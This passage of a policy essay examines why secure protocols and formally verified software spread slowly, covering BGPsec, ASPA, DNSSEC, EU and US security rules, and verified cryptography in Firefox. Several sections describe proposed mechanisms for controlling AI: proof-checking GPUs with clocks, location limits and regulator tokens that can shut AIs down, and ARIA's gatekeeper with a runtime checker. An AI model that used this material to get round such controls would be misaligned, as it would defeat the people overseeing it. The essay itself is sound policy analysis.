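Manufacturers and operators might have tried harder if a partial rollout had offered more benefit. In *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013) used a map of 39,056 networks to simulate attacks, assuming that origin validation was already in place everywhere. In each attack, one network falsely claimed a direct connection to its victim. They measured the share of other networks that still chose a genuine route, averaged over all possible attackers and victims.

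Without any BGPsec, that share was already at least 60%. Origin validation gives some protection even against attacks it can't detect, because the attacker has to list the victim at the end of its false path. This makes the path one step longer than if the attacker had claimed the victim's addresses as its own, and networks tend to prefer short paths.

How much security BGPsec adds depends on how operators use its signatures. A network that adopts it must still accept unsigned routes, or it would lose access to much of the internet, so its operator has to decide how strongly to prefer signed ones. Operators normally rank routes by cost first, preferring those through customers who pay them, then those through partners with whom they exchange traffic free, and lastly those through providers they have to pay. Among routes of the same kind, they choose the shortest. The table shows the results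 for three ways of adding security to this ranking. The second column comes from a survey of 100 operators, some of whom didn't answer the question, and the last from a simulated rollout to as many as half of all networks.

| Priority of signed routes | Operators who would choose it | Upper limit on networks protected, whoever adopts | Gain when the victim is a large content provider |
|---|---|---|---|
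| Before cost and length | 10% | about 100% | at least 26 points |
| After cost, before length | 20% | 89% | at least 9.4 points |
| After cost and length | 41% | 75% | at least 4 points |

Under the most popular policy, BGPsec could raise the protected share by at most 15 points, from 60% to 75%, and a realistic rollout would raise it by much less. Operators have good reasons for this policy, since using a signed route through an expensive provider would cost them money every day to guard against an attack that may never happen.

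An attacker can exploit the policy through a *downgrade*. In one example from the simulation, a web-hosting company has a fully signed route to the large network Level 3 through a provider it pays. The attacker falsely claims to be connected to Level 3, and the claim reaches the company through a partner that charges nothing. The company switches to the free route, even though it and every network on the signed route have adopted BGPsec. A machine-checked proof that BGPsec's signatures work would not change any figure in the table, because these attacks use routes that carry no signatures.

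The biggest networks are poor places to start. Most other networks reach them through providers they have to pay, so almost any false route looks cheaper. When Lychev and colleagues secured all 13 of the largest networks and the small customers attached to them, together about 20% of all networks, the average gain for those networks was below 0.2 points under either of the more popular policies. Starting with 13 networks from the next tier produced a larger gain, but still only about 1 point.

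Adoption can even harm those who stay out. Ozment and Schechter assume that extra adopters never reduce the benefit to those who have already joined, but they don't address the effect on those who haven't. In the simulation, a Polish internet provider that hadn't adopted BGPsec lost its protection when its supplier adopted it. The supplier switched to a longer, signed route, which left the attacker's route as the shorter of the Polish firm's two options. Lychev and colleagues prove that this can't happen if networks consider signatures only after cost and length. That policy is the only one that never harms non-adopters, but it also gives the least protection.

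When networks rank signatures differently, a link failure can also leave routing stuck in an unintended state even after the link recovers. Lychev and colleagues therefore advise all networks to use the same ranking, which would require operators to agree on a policy as well as a protocol.

The study uses a map from 2012 and covers only one kind of attack, but adding more than 550,000 links that the map might have missed barely changed the main results. The protocol can work well, but only if operators put signatures first, and few say they would do so. Under that policy, a rollout to half of all networks would protect about 24 points more.

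### A cheaper way to check paths

Engineers have since turned to a simpler design called ASPA (Autonomous System Provider Authorization). Each network publishes a signed list of its providers, and other networks can reject a path that contradicts the list. As with origin validation, the records travel separately from BGP's messages, which stay the same. An attacker inventing a path must avoid networks that have published lists, so every new list removes some of the attacker's options.

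*Securing BGP ASAP* (2025) compared ASPA with several alternatives and found that it gives significant protection even when only some networks adopt it, far more than origin validation alone or BGPsec. ASPA also works when the largest networks don't adopt it, so smaller ones don't have to wait for them. A competing design, BGP-iSec, protected even better, but it requires routers to do public-key cryptography whenever they import or export a route, which is one of the drawbacks that counted against BGPsec.

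It is too early to know whether ASPA will spread. The number of networks with a published list rose from 87 to 556 during 2025, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026). By July 2026, 2.54% of all networks had one, according to Hurricane Electric's figures. Checking the lists is further behind. Open-source routing software supports it well, but some commercial manufacturers are still developing their versions (APNIC, 2026). SIDN's *Adoption of RPKI/ROV security protocol progressing very quickly* quotes Snijders's view that 100 large internet exchanges, where many networks connect, could make an immediate difference by turning on these checks.

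ASPA shows that better technical work can lower the critical mass. A confined AI might be very good at finding such designs, but people would have to specify the goal. A requirement such as "protects most users when a tenth of networks have adopted" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how operators choose routes, and Lychev and colleagues had to rely on a survey for part of that information. A proof that a design works would depend on assumptions about operators' behavior that the proof could not verify.

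### Secure domain names

The Domain Name System (DNS) is the internet's directory, turning names such as example.com into addresses. The original design has no protection against forged answers. An extension called DNSSEC adds a chain of signatures. The user's software starts with one public key, for the top level of the directory. The top level signs the key for .com, .com signs the key for example.com, and example.com signs its own address.

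DNSSEC needs domain owners to sign their records and operators to run software that checks the signatures. Ozment and Schechter compare these two groups to video shops and people with video recorders, since neither gains much without the other. If 30% of lookups were for signed names and, independently, 30% of users had software that checked signatures (invented figures), DNSSEC would protect only 9% of lookups, the product of the two shares.

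Other parties had little reason to help. A registry, which runs a domain such as .com, might need two to three times as much bandwidth for the signed records. Ozment and Schechter quote an engineer who led the relevant standards group as seeing "no obvious immediate benefits" for registries. They discuss a suspicion that VeriSign, which ran .com, would delay DNSSEC because it sold website certificates that the protocol could partly replace. They doubt this because competition had already made the simplest certificates very cheap.

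The owner of a domain name could end up worse off by signing it. *Measuring the Practical Impact of DNSSEC Deployment* (Lian, Rescorla and colleagues, 2013) explains that signing protects visitors whose software checks the signatures, but prevents some visitors with faulty software from reaching the site. If this happened to one visitor in a thousand (another invented figure), a shop with a million customers would immediately lose contact with a thousand of them in return for protection against an attack that might never happen.

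In 2006, Ozment and Schechter expected a combination of government purchasing rules, bundling and subsidies to bring DNSSEC into wide use among those who would benefit, although they weren't sure how quickly. Adoption was slower than they hoped. In *When can bundling help adoption of network technologies or services?*, Weber, Guérin and de Oliveira list DNSSEC, BGPsec and IPv6 as technologies whose slow adoption people often blame on the gap between cost and initial value. *Measuring the Deployment of DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals*, by Misell, Steurer and colleagues, dates the idea of DNSSEC to more than 30 years ago and studies a recent attempt to make deployment easier by automating the step that connects a newly signed domain name to the chain of trust above it.

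DNSSEC's slow progress also held back other protocols, since a protocol that lacks critical mass can keep others from reaching it. Ozment and Schechter hoped that domain owners would use signed DNS records to announce that they always sign their e-mail or always use HTTPS. Bob could then have reliably looked up whether Alice always signs her e-mail.

### What a transition plan must contain

The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the internet's technical standards, drew on this kind of experience in a document known as RFC 8170. Thaler (2017), in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, edited it for the board and gives six things that a good plan should include:

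- an account of what people already run, including versions that depart from the standard
- the incentives of everyone whose help the plan needs
- the phases of the change, with criteria for moving from one to the next
- a way to measure success
- a fallback in case the change goes wrong
- a way to inform the people affected and take in their feedback

Thaler's section on incentives is the most relevant to BGPsec and DNSSEC. It says change is easiest when the benefits outweigh the costs for each party separately, and warns that wishful thinking can mislead planners. A plan for BGPsec that assumed operators would put signatures ahead of cost would have made this mistake. The costs include staff training, billing and legal obligations as well as equipment, and better proofs do little to reduce them.

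Planners must also decide whether to switch everyone on a single "flag day" or let the old and new protocols run side by side. Flag days are impractical with so many independent parties. Running both protocols is expensive and lets attackers use the weaker one or trick a computer into falling back on it, as in the attack on the web-hosting company. The longer the overlap lasts, the more new equipment people may install that uses the old protocol.

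The rollout of IPv6 shows how a planner can get some of the advantages of a flag day. IPv6 isn't compatible with IPv4, and companies feared that if they turned it on first and something broke, their customers would go to competitors. On World IPv6 Day, participants turned it on together, planning to switch back at the end of the day. Some found no problems and left it on. The Internet Society, a non-profit, later persuaded competitors to switch permanently at the same time for World IPv6 Launch. Thaler credits the Society with much of that event's success.

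The Internet Society could only ask for adoption. The US communications regulator could set June 12, 2009 as the deadline for ending analogue television broadcasts, but no regulator has that power over the whole internet. Ozment and Schechter ruled out a global mandate for DNSSEC because the US government couldn't impose one on other countries.

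## Political will: when governments require safer technology

A government can set deadlines, make companies pay for the damage their software causes, and refuse to buy products that fall short. A company that pays for proofs while its rivals don't must raise its prices or accept lower profits, but a government can remove that disadvantage by imposing the same cost on all of them. The recent rules in Europe and the United States use these powers to require better security, but none requires a proof.

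### The lawsuits that never came

According to Andronick, Tony Hoare hoped in his 1969 paper on proving programs correct that the law would treat deploying unverified software as negligence. Forty years later, Hoare wrote that he had expected the fear of expensive lawsuits to push companies towards verification. This didn't happen because "the defense of 'state-of-the-art' practice would always prevail".

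A company can defend itself against a claim of negligence by showing that it took the same precautions as other competent companies, so a developer isn't negligent for failing to verify its software when no one else does. Liability should raise e, the share of the harm that the developer bears. In the earlier example, where a proof prevents $10 million of harm, raising e from 10% to 100% would raise the most a developer would pay for the proof from $1 million to $10 million. But this defence keeps e low until verification is common, and verification stays rare while e is low. Liability therefore also needs a critical mass of developers to verify their software before it can push others to do so.

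Hoare came to think that lower costs were a far more effective incentive. Andronick agrees, and adds that more success stories would help make verification the accepted practice. Cheap AI-written proofs could also weaken the legal defence, because if Microsoft can verify cryptographic code for a few dollars per line, a court may ask why a competitor didn't. That argument would be much weaker for software with no published standard to verify it against.

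A legislature can write the standard of care into law, as Varian recommended for systems that are only as strong as their weakest link. It doesn't have to wait for common practice to change.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for most hardware and software sold commercially in the EU, including smart door locks and baby monitors. It entered into force on December 10, 2024, but its duties apply in stages. Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report severe incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives the time limit as 24 hours. Before then, companies mostly shared such information voluntarily, as Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026) notes.

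Most of the other duties apply from December 11, 2027. From that date, makers may sell a product only if it meets the Act's essential security requirements and they have proper processes for handling vulnerabilities. TechTarget's *EU Cyber Resilience Act reporting* lists fines, recalls, market bans and personal liability among the possible consequences for companies that aren't ready.

Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025) reproduces the requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. A product must have "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". It must also go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, where the maker's risk assessment shows these conditions to be relevant. The Act's preamble calls for "technology-neutral" requirements, so makers can choose how to meet them, and a thoroughly tested product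 can pass as easily as a formally verified one.

Because the requirement covers only "known" flaws, a door lock with a flaw that nobody has found can go on sale alongside a similar lock with a proof that excludes such flaws. The proof helps its maker later, if attackers find the flaw in the other lock and that lock's maker has to report and repair it. The requirement also gives companies a reason not to look for flaws. A company that attempts a proof and discovers an exploitable flaw must fix it before selling the product, while a competitor that never looked has nothing to fix. The duty to assess risks and provide appropriate security limits this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

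The legal duty has conditions that resemble the assumptions in a proof. Under Article 6, as reproduced in Springlex's *Requirements for products with digital elements* (2024), the duty applies when users install and maintain the product properly and use it as intended or in ways the maker could reasonably foresee. Because it includes foreseeable uses, the duty may cover more than a proof does. A proof of a sorting routine can assume that callers never pass it a circular comparison, but if a popular programming shortcut produces one, a company that sold the routine might struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen this.

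The Act largely exempts old equipment. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, products on the market before December 11, 2027 generally come under it only if someone substantially modifies them later. The reporting duty does cover old products, including those the maker no longer supports, but makers don't have to search them for flaws. If owners replaced a tenth of the original equipment each year (a hypothetical rate), half of it would still be in use after five years.

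The Act also exempts free software that nobody makes money from, and it places only light duties on the foundations that support such software. The volunteers behind a free verified library therefore have few, if any, obligations under the Act. A company that builds the library into a product must still meet the requirements for that product, which gives it some reason to prefer a verified library.

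The Act harmonises the rules across the EU, so national governments can't add their own security requirements as a condition of sale, such as proofs for every router. But any buyer, public or private, can set stricter requirements for products it uses itself. Governments can also set stricter rules for the technology that essential organisations use, and for anything they buy for defence or national security. A ministry willing to pay for it could therefore already require a verified operating-system kernel in its own equipment.

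For AI risk, the larger gap is that the Act regulates only products. It covers remote computing that a product needs to work, but its preamble says this doesn't extend to securing the maker's network as a whole. The Act would probably not require an AI company to secure its most dangerous model if the company kept that model on its own servers and sold no product based on it.

### Advice and deadlines in the United States

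The US government has been more specific about the remedy it wants but has mostly given advice. In October 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published voluntary guidance on bad practices in software security. They urged companies that make software for critical infrastructure to publish, by January 1, 2026, a plan for dealing with memory-safety flaws in their existing products. They also advised against other practices, such as default passwords, but didn't ask companies to prove their software correct.

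The government has been much firmer about *post-quantum cryptography*, encryption and signature methods that should resist attack by quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break many of the methods now in use. On June 22, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets two deadlines for federal agencies' most valuable and critical systems. Infosecurity Magazine reports that these systems must use post-quantum methods for key establishment, the step in which two computers agree on a secret key, by December 31, 2030, and for digital signatures by December 31, 2031. The previous deadline was 2035, according to *The U.S. government pushes internal PQC migration deadline from 2035 to 2031*, a blog post from Sectigo, a company that sells digital certificates.

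Key establishment comes first because adversaries can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once they have a suitable quantum computer. If an agency sends records in 2029 that must stay secret for ten years, the old encryption fails to protect them if such a computer exists at any time before 2039. Forged signatures are less urgent because the forger needs the quantum computer at the time of the forgery.

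Digital Watch's *US sets post-quantum cryptography deadlines for federal systems* describes the order's first steps. Each agency had 30 days to appoint someone to lead its migration. The Office of Management and Budget, which supervises the agencies for the president, had 90 days to issue guidance requiring them to review their inventories and submit plans. The 90 days ended on September 20, so the agencies' required work in late 2026 is mostly paperwork, and their compliance reveals little about how many systems have changed. The order excludes national security systems and sets up a pilot project at the Department of Commerce, which will run until the end of 2027, according to SecurityWeek.

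The president can use the order to instruct federal agencies, but the State Department can only encourage and assist foreign governments and the operators of critical infrastructure. Sectigo and ComplianceHub.Wiki both report that the order also reaches the government's suppliers, through federal purchasing rules. This could benefit the suppliers' other customers, since a supplier that has built a post-quantum version for its largest customer has little reason to maintain a weaker one for everyone else.

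Like the EU's Act, the order rewards compliance. An agency meets the deadline by using the standardised methods, whether or not anyone has proved the code correct. SymCrypt's SHA-3 bug, which could overwrite output that the post-quantum method ML-KEM needed, shows that code that follows a good standard can still contain a serious mistake.

Even so, a deadline like this makes proofs easier to adopt. Suppose, with invented figures for illustration, that switching to a new cryptographic library costs an organisation $1 million in testing and disruption, and that choosing a verified library adds $50,000. Normally the benefits of the proof would have to justify the full $1,050,000, but when the law already requires the switch, they have to justify only the extra $50,000. A confined AI could help by supplying verified versions of the new methods well before 2030. Ho and colleagues have already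 proved Microsoft's ML-KEM code correct. The libraries would still need to pass the government's certification tests.

### Hardware that refuses unproved programs

To prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, which none of these rules is designed to do, Tegmark and Omohundro want governments to require *provably compliant hardware*. It would run only programs that carry a machine-checkable proof that they meet a specification, with stricter specifications for riskier programs. Checking need not slow a chip down much, because the operating system could record which programs had passed.

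Their first targets are nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, which they want to protect from attack by hostile AI. Their next targets are GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models, and the factories and supply chains that produce them. A GPU could have a clock that stops an AI after a set date, or a location sensor that stops it outside a permitted area. It could also require a steady supply of digital tokens from a regulator. If the tokens expired quickly, the regulator could shut down every AI that depended on them by ceasing to issue them.

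This plan would require chip companies to redesign their products, and the proofs would have to cover the physical device as well as the software. Somebody would then have to check that the finished chips matched the approved design. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack in which a manufacturer hides one extra component in a chip, and a rare instruction slowly charges that component until it opens a back door. They suggest protecting factories, tracking chips after manufacture, and designing chips so that sensors can detect such tampering more easily. Chips could also erase their secret keys when they sense tampering, although an attacker could trigger the erasure deliberately to disable them.

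Governments would have to make proof-checking hardware compulsory. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to drug approval, where a company must satisfy the regulator before it can sell a drug. They say enforcement would be fully automatic because the hardware couldn't physically run a forbidden program, but that is true only of compliant chips. Some authority would still have to find and stop companies that sell ordinary chips. The many GPUs already in use don't check proofs either, so governments would have to collect them, restrict them or wait for them to wear out.

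The cost to AI companies could be enormous. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful AI programs allowed to run would generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings are too messy to verify. They want other AI tools to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, so a strict version of the rule would ban the industry's main products until someone made that conversion work. A weaker specification, such as one requiring proof that the program can't run without a valid token, would be much easier to meet, but meeting it would show nothing about what the AI does while it runs.

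The proponents of a worldwide hardware mandate argue that normal political and corporate processes can't stop malicious people from running openly available AI on whatever hardware they can get. But the mandate depends on those same processes, because legislators would have to pass it before verified chips could make it hard to break. The proponents also worry that an AI company might capture the government that is supposed to regulate it.

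### What one state outside the rules can do

A mandate for secure door locks still does some good if a neighbouring country doesn't adopt it, but a mandate for GPUs may not, because a single determined state could build a dangerous AI with chips that don't comply. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the world has 10 million suitable chips, a dangerous AI needs 100,000 of them, and 98% of all chips comply. The remaining 200,000 are more than enough. If better methods halve the number needed each year, then after three years 12,500 chips suffice, and more than 99.875% of chips would have to comply to prevent it.

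A state outside the agreement could also attract companies that found the proofs too expensive, and members that saw it pulling ahead might leave the agreement. The token scheme adds a sovereignty problem, because whoever issues the tokens can switch off other countries' AI. It is hard to imagine the United States or China giving the other that power.

Some of Tegmark and Omohundro's proposals don't have this weakness. A government can decide on its own to verify the controls on its nuclear weapons, which makes those weapons harder for any AI to seize, including one built abroad.

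### Safeguarded AI and its gatekeeper

The best-funded test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its first director, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed a *gatekeeper*, a set of AI tools and checks that decides whether another AI may control a real system, such as an electricity grid. AI and human experts would first build a mathematical model of the grid and define harm. The AI controller could then go into service only with a proof that its chance of causing harm was below a fixed limit. In one example, the specification has the form

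P(someone comes to harm with the AI in control, but would not have if it had done nothing) < 1 in 10,000.

The comparison with doing nothing keeps the AI from being blamed for accidents that would have happened anyway.

A grid operator would need people who could audit the model, because the proof doesn't cover dangers the model leaves out. While the AI ran, the operator would have to check incoming data for signs that the model no longer matched reality. In one version of the design, a second checker examines each action in advance and hands control to a simpler backup if it can't confirm that the action is safe. Before the AI was deployed, the people affected would have to agree on an acceptable level of risk and give their approval.

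Ammann, Dalrymple's successor, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that a proof is worth only as much as "the set of parties willing to act on it". A regulator that receives a proof from a company needs good reason to believe it applies to the system the company is actually running, but the company may want to keep that system's details secret. Ammann names several existing techniques that might help, including *zero-knowledge proofs*, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why. She says these techniques need further work before they fit this problem.

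The programme has since narrowed its aims. To answer the objection that nobody would use such systems, Dalrymple's thesis included a stage in which an organisation would run a safeguarded AI in earnest and show that it could overcome the barriers to adoption. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, says that ARIA cancelled the planned second round of projects on physical systems but would let the first-round projects finish. ARIA now funds eight cybersecurity projects, on problems such as containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. It is also building free tools that let many AI agents produce verified software. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

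ARIA gives the speed of AI progress as the main reason. It had hoped that developers might not make the riskiest AI openly available, but now considers that hope disproved. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper "has become less likely", so the programme has turned to making society more resilient.

In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said his leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall. It would protect connections within power grids, water systems and air traffic control that once ran on dedicated wires and now use the internet. A firewall is far less ambitious than the gatekeeper but far easier to deploy, because a utility could probably adopt one without waiting for a treaty or for the public to agree on an acceptable level of risk.

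### Agreements that each side can check

So far, political will has come before the technology, but Dalrymple argues that the technology can come first. States may refuse to restrain their AI because they see no safe and worthwhile alternative, or because they can't tell whether their rivals are keeping a promise. He suggests that the gatekeeper, if it worked, could provide both such an alternative and a way to check on rivals.

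His condition is that the safe path takes less than 15 years and yields, along the way, more than 5% of the value that unconstrained AI could produce. Under some assumptions, no state would then gain by leaving an agreement that the others kept, a situation game theorists call a *Nash equilibrium*.

A much simpler model than his shows how this could work. In it, safe AI is eventually worth 100 to each of two states. The careful path takes 15 years, and each year of delay subtracts 1 from that value, except that 5% of the benefits arrive early, so the total loss is 15 × 0.95 = 14.25. If either state races, there is a 25% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. A state that races alone and avoids catastrophe takes 10 from the other. All of these values are invented except the 15 years and the 5%.

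| | Other state is careful | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state is careful | 85.75 | 56.8 |
| This state races | 82.5 | 75 |

If a state is sure that its rival is being careful, it does best by being careful too, with a payoff of 85.75 compared with 82.5 for racing. If its rival is racing, it does better to race. The outcome depends on what each state believes about the other. In this model, a state should stay careful only if it puts the chance that its rival is secretly racing below about 15%. A mechanism that lowered both states' estimates from 30% to 5% would lead them to keep an agreement that neither would otherwise keep.

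Dalrymple wants states to be able to use the programme's proof checker to verify certificates that each other's AI systems follow agreed international rules. This is partly why he wanted the checker and its modelling language to be free and open, without patents that would complicate shared use. He notes that zero-knowledge proofs might let states that distrust each other check such claims, although these proofs still require substantial computation. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a later version of the thesis, also considered joint funding and working groups with other countries.

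But a certificate covers only the system that a state declares, so it can't show that the state has no second data centre running something else. Finding one would take inspectors, satellite images, records of chip sales or informants, and a rival state would have to trust that evidence. A confined AI could write the checker and produce the certificates, but it couldn't search for an undeclared data centre.

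The model also assumes that both states take the danger seriously. If a government thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% instead of 25%, it expects 0.9 × 110 = 99 from racing alone and 85.75 from being careful. It would race even if it could verify everything its rival did. A proof that a particular AI system is safe gives that government no new reason to think other systems are dangerous.

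## How fast people adopt, and when a few decisions are enough

Some verified software spreads without a law or treaty. In 2017, Mozilla shipped verified cryptographic code in its Firefox browser about two months after adding it to a test version, and users received it in an ordinary update. Other improvements take years to be adopted, even when nobody disputes their value. Much of the difference comes from how many people must decide.

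### Verified cryptography in Firefox, Chrome and Python

Mozilla took the code from HACL*, a library of cryptographic algorithms. Researchers wrote the library and proved it correct in a language called F*, then translated it automatically into C. HACL* is part of Project Everest, which Microsoft Research started in 2016 with the French institute INRIA and Carnegie Mellon University.

The paper that introduced the HACL* library appeared in 2017. On September 13 of that year, Mozilla's *Verified cryptography for Firefox 57* (2017) announced that the test version of Firefox now used the library's code for Curve25519, a key-establishment method. A link post by Willison (2017) confirms that Mozilla had shipped the code by November 16. According to Crypto ID's *Performance Improvements via Formally Verified Cryptography in Firefox*, a repost of a Mozilla article, Firefox 60 added ChaCha20 and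 Poly1305, which together encrypt messages and detect tampering, in May 2018. Three more versions, the last in July 2020, expanded the verified code and made it faster.

Other projects adopted verified code too. The main paper on Fiat-Crypto, a tool that generates proved code for the arithmetic inside such algorithms, appeared in 2019. Ho and colleagues report that Google uses the tool in BoringSSL, the cryptographic library behind the Chrome browser. *Functional Pearl* (Protzenko and Ho, 2021) already listed Chrome among the products with verified cryptography. Python adopted HACL*'s hash functions, including SHA-3, in version 3.12 (October 2023), six years after Firefox first used code from the library. *Project Everest*, a June 2026 retrospective by Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues, adds the Linux kernel and the WireGuard VPN to the list of users.

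### Why the swap was easy

Curve25519 is a small function that takes two strings of 32 bytes and returns a third. Every correct version gives the same answer, so Mozilla could replace the old code without changing the programs that called it. Websites at the other end of the connection didn't have to change either, so Mozilla didn't need a critical mass of other adopters, as it would with a new protocol. The verified code was also 29% faster, at 19,500 operations per second compared with 15,100 in Mozilla's measurements, although the figure in the announcement is almost 20%.

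Few people had to agree to use HACL\* in Firefox. Firefox gets its cryptography from a library called NSS, which Mozilla develops with Red Hat and others, according to the slides *HACL\* in Mozilla Firefox* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2018). Red Hat uses NSS in its own version of Linux, so a handful of maintainers can decide for both groups of users. Automatic updates then deliver the new code to Firefox users.

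The researchers also made concessions. Protzenko and Ho say their tools must produce C that looks hand-written, because Firefox, Linux and others would not adopt it otherwise. This requirement ruled out some programming techniques that would have made the researchers' work easier.

Project Everest had less success with its larger aim of replacing most of the software behind secure web connections within five years. Its small algorithms spread, but the team never finished the proof for its version of miTLS, which covers the whole security protocol. Ahman and colleagues conclude that verified components succeed when engineers can fit them in one at a time. A large system takes too much integration work and may still not do everything the old one did. This comparison is better than most because the same team worked on both the algorithms and miTLS, but size alone doesn't explain the difference,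 since the unfinished proof also hurt miTLS's adoption.

### Verified parts in unverified surroundings

The quick adoptions usually covered only part of a library. In 2021, Protzenko and Ho wrote that nobody had replaced an entire cryptographic library such as NSS with a verified one. Projects had instead replaced single algorithms, or even parts of an algorithm.

EverCrypt, also from Project Everest, is a much more complete library. It combines HACL*'s C code with verified assembly code and chooses the best version of each algorithm for the processor it runs on. But Ho and colleagues report that adopters commonly kept their own unverified code for detecting the processor's features and choosing among versions. A bug in that code may cause the program to use instructions the processor doesn't have and crash, even though every algorithm is correct.

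HACL* once had a similar fault. Its ordinary code shared files with code for processors that have special instructions. The compiler used those instructions in both, so the ordinary version crashed on machines that lacked them.

Hash functions have another weak point in the surrounding code. They process data in blocks of fixed size, but data arrives in pieces of any length, so the program has to store the leftovers until a block is full. Protzenko and Ho point out that the reference code for one hash function, BLAKE, had a bug in this storage for seven years before anyone noticed. They proved the storage code correct once, in a general form, and applied it to 14 verified hash and authentication routines. This roughly halved the proof they had to write per line of C. A confined AI could do a great deal of such work, and as the verified part grew, adopters would need less code of their own.

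Swapping in a verified fragment of a library can therefore very quickly raise the share of systems that run verified code, but it may prevent only a small share of the incidents that a proof of the whole library would prevent.

### Thousands of reported flaws and few repairs

Most repairs to known security flaws are small, and hardly anyone needs persuading that a flaw is bad, so these repairs might be expected to spread quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which it and about 50 partners use its model Claude Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and publishes running totals. The table's May figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and Coopersmith's mailing-list post *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The November figures come from the dashboard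 itself (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a released fix | 97 | 629 |
| Fixes as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

The November count of suspected flaws also includes flaws found by other Claude models, so the first row isn't strictly comparable. The share of reports with a fix doubled, but the number without one tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Between the two dates, maintainers released about 23 fixes a week. At that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

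The pace may be rising, though. VulnCheck, a security company, counted 202 fixed findings about five months into the project. If its count is comparable to Anthropic's, most of the 629 fixes came later.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Many maintainers were still within the 90 days that the industry usually allows before publishing a flaw. Some had repaired flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had probably missed some fixes. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, also had more reports than they could handle, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

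The first reason no longer applies to the early reports. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by May 22, at least 967 of those 1,596 reports had no known fix more than five months later. Some may have been false alarms, since Anthropic had sent 1,129 of them to maintainers without an independent check. But by November outside firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, so probably only a small part of the 967 were false alarms.

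In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier finds it odd that almost none of the flaws have been fixed and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust data it won't release. Anthropic's public ledger partly meets this objection by giving a hash of each finding's details, so that anyone can check later that Anthropic hasn't altered them. Until the details are published, outsiders still can't tell whether a flaw is real.

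Companies that repair their own code seem to move much faster. Users of a new Anthropic security tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, and Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. These figures aren't directly comparable with the open-source ones, because the flaws may be less serious and far more people may have worked on them. But a company can fix a flaw in its own program as soon as it decides to, while an outsider has to write a report and wait for a volunteer to act on it.

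All these totals count written fixes, and Anthropic warns that users may not have installed them widely. One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptographic library that runs on billions of devices. It would let an attacker forge certificates and run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The library now has a fix, but a company that built wolfSSL into a camera or a router must still produce an update, and the owner must install it. If makers issued updates for half of the devices and owners installed half of those updates (both shares are invented), three-quarters of the devices would remain vulnerable.

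This delay becomes more dangerous as AI improves, because the same models that find flaws also make them easier and quicker to exploit. Machine-checked proofs could shorten part of the delay. A maintainer has much less to review when a repair comes with a proof that it removes the faulty memory access and changes nothing else.

### How much time instant proofs save

Suppose that proving a program correct takes 12 months and getting it into use takes another 24. These figures are invented, but they show the limit of what a faster prover can achieve. An AI that found proofs instantly would cut the total from 36 months to 24. In general, if the proof takes p months and adoption takes q, instant proofs speed up the whole process by a factor of

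(p + q)/q,

which is 1.5 here. If adoption took only two months, as it nearly did for Firefox's first verified algorithm, the total would fall from 14 months to 2, and the factor would be 7. Cheap proofs therefore matter most where adoption is already quick.

The saving shrinks if people can begin adoption before the proof is complete. Suppose 9 of the 24 months go on budgets, training and preparing the old system, and this work needs only the specification. With a 12-month proof, the total is 12 + 15 = 27 months. With an instant proof, it is 9 + 15 = 24 months, so the AI saves only three months.

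But both calculations assume that somebody would have paid for the slow proof. At the price of seL4's proof, most programs would never have had one, so for them cheap proofs could mean waiting 24 months instead of forever.

### Whether past rates predict future ones

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, published on the forum LessWrong in August 2024, Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to prove things about the real world. He adds that engineers have understood such practical limits for decades, and he finds it puzzling that leading advocates of proofs for AI safety have mostly dismissed them. If he is right, the limited use of formal methods so far is a reason for caution about relying on them for AI safety.

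Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Provably safe systems*, replied in the comments. He accepted that limited use is some evidence of big obstacles, but argued that circumstances were about to change because software would face much more powerful attackers and AI would become much better at mathematics. He cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026, and thought this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications.

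His forecast about mathematics has held up well. Ho and colleagues note that AI models can now settle open problems with proofs in Lean. Claude Opus 5 succeeded every time on seven difficult proofs about cryptographic code, each of which would have taken a person hours. It was about 2.8 times as fast as the slightly older Opus 4.8 and cost 2.5 times less.

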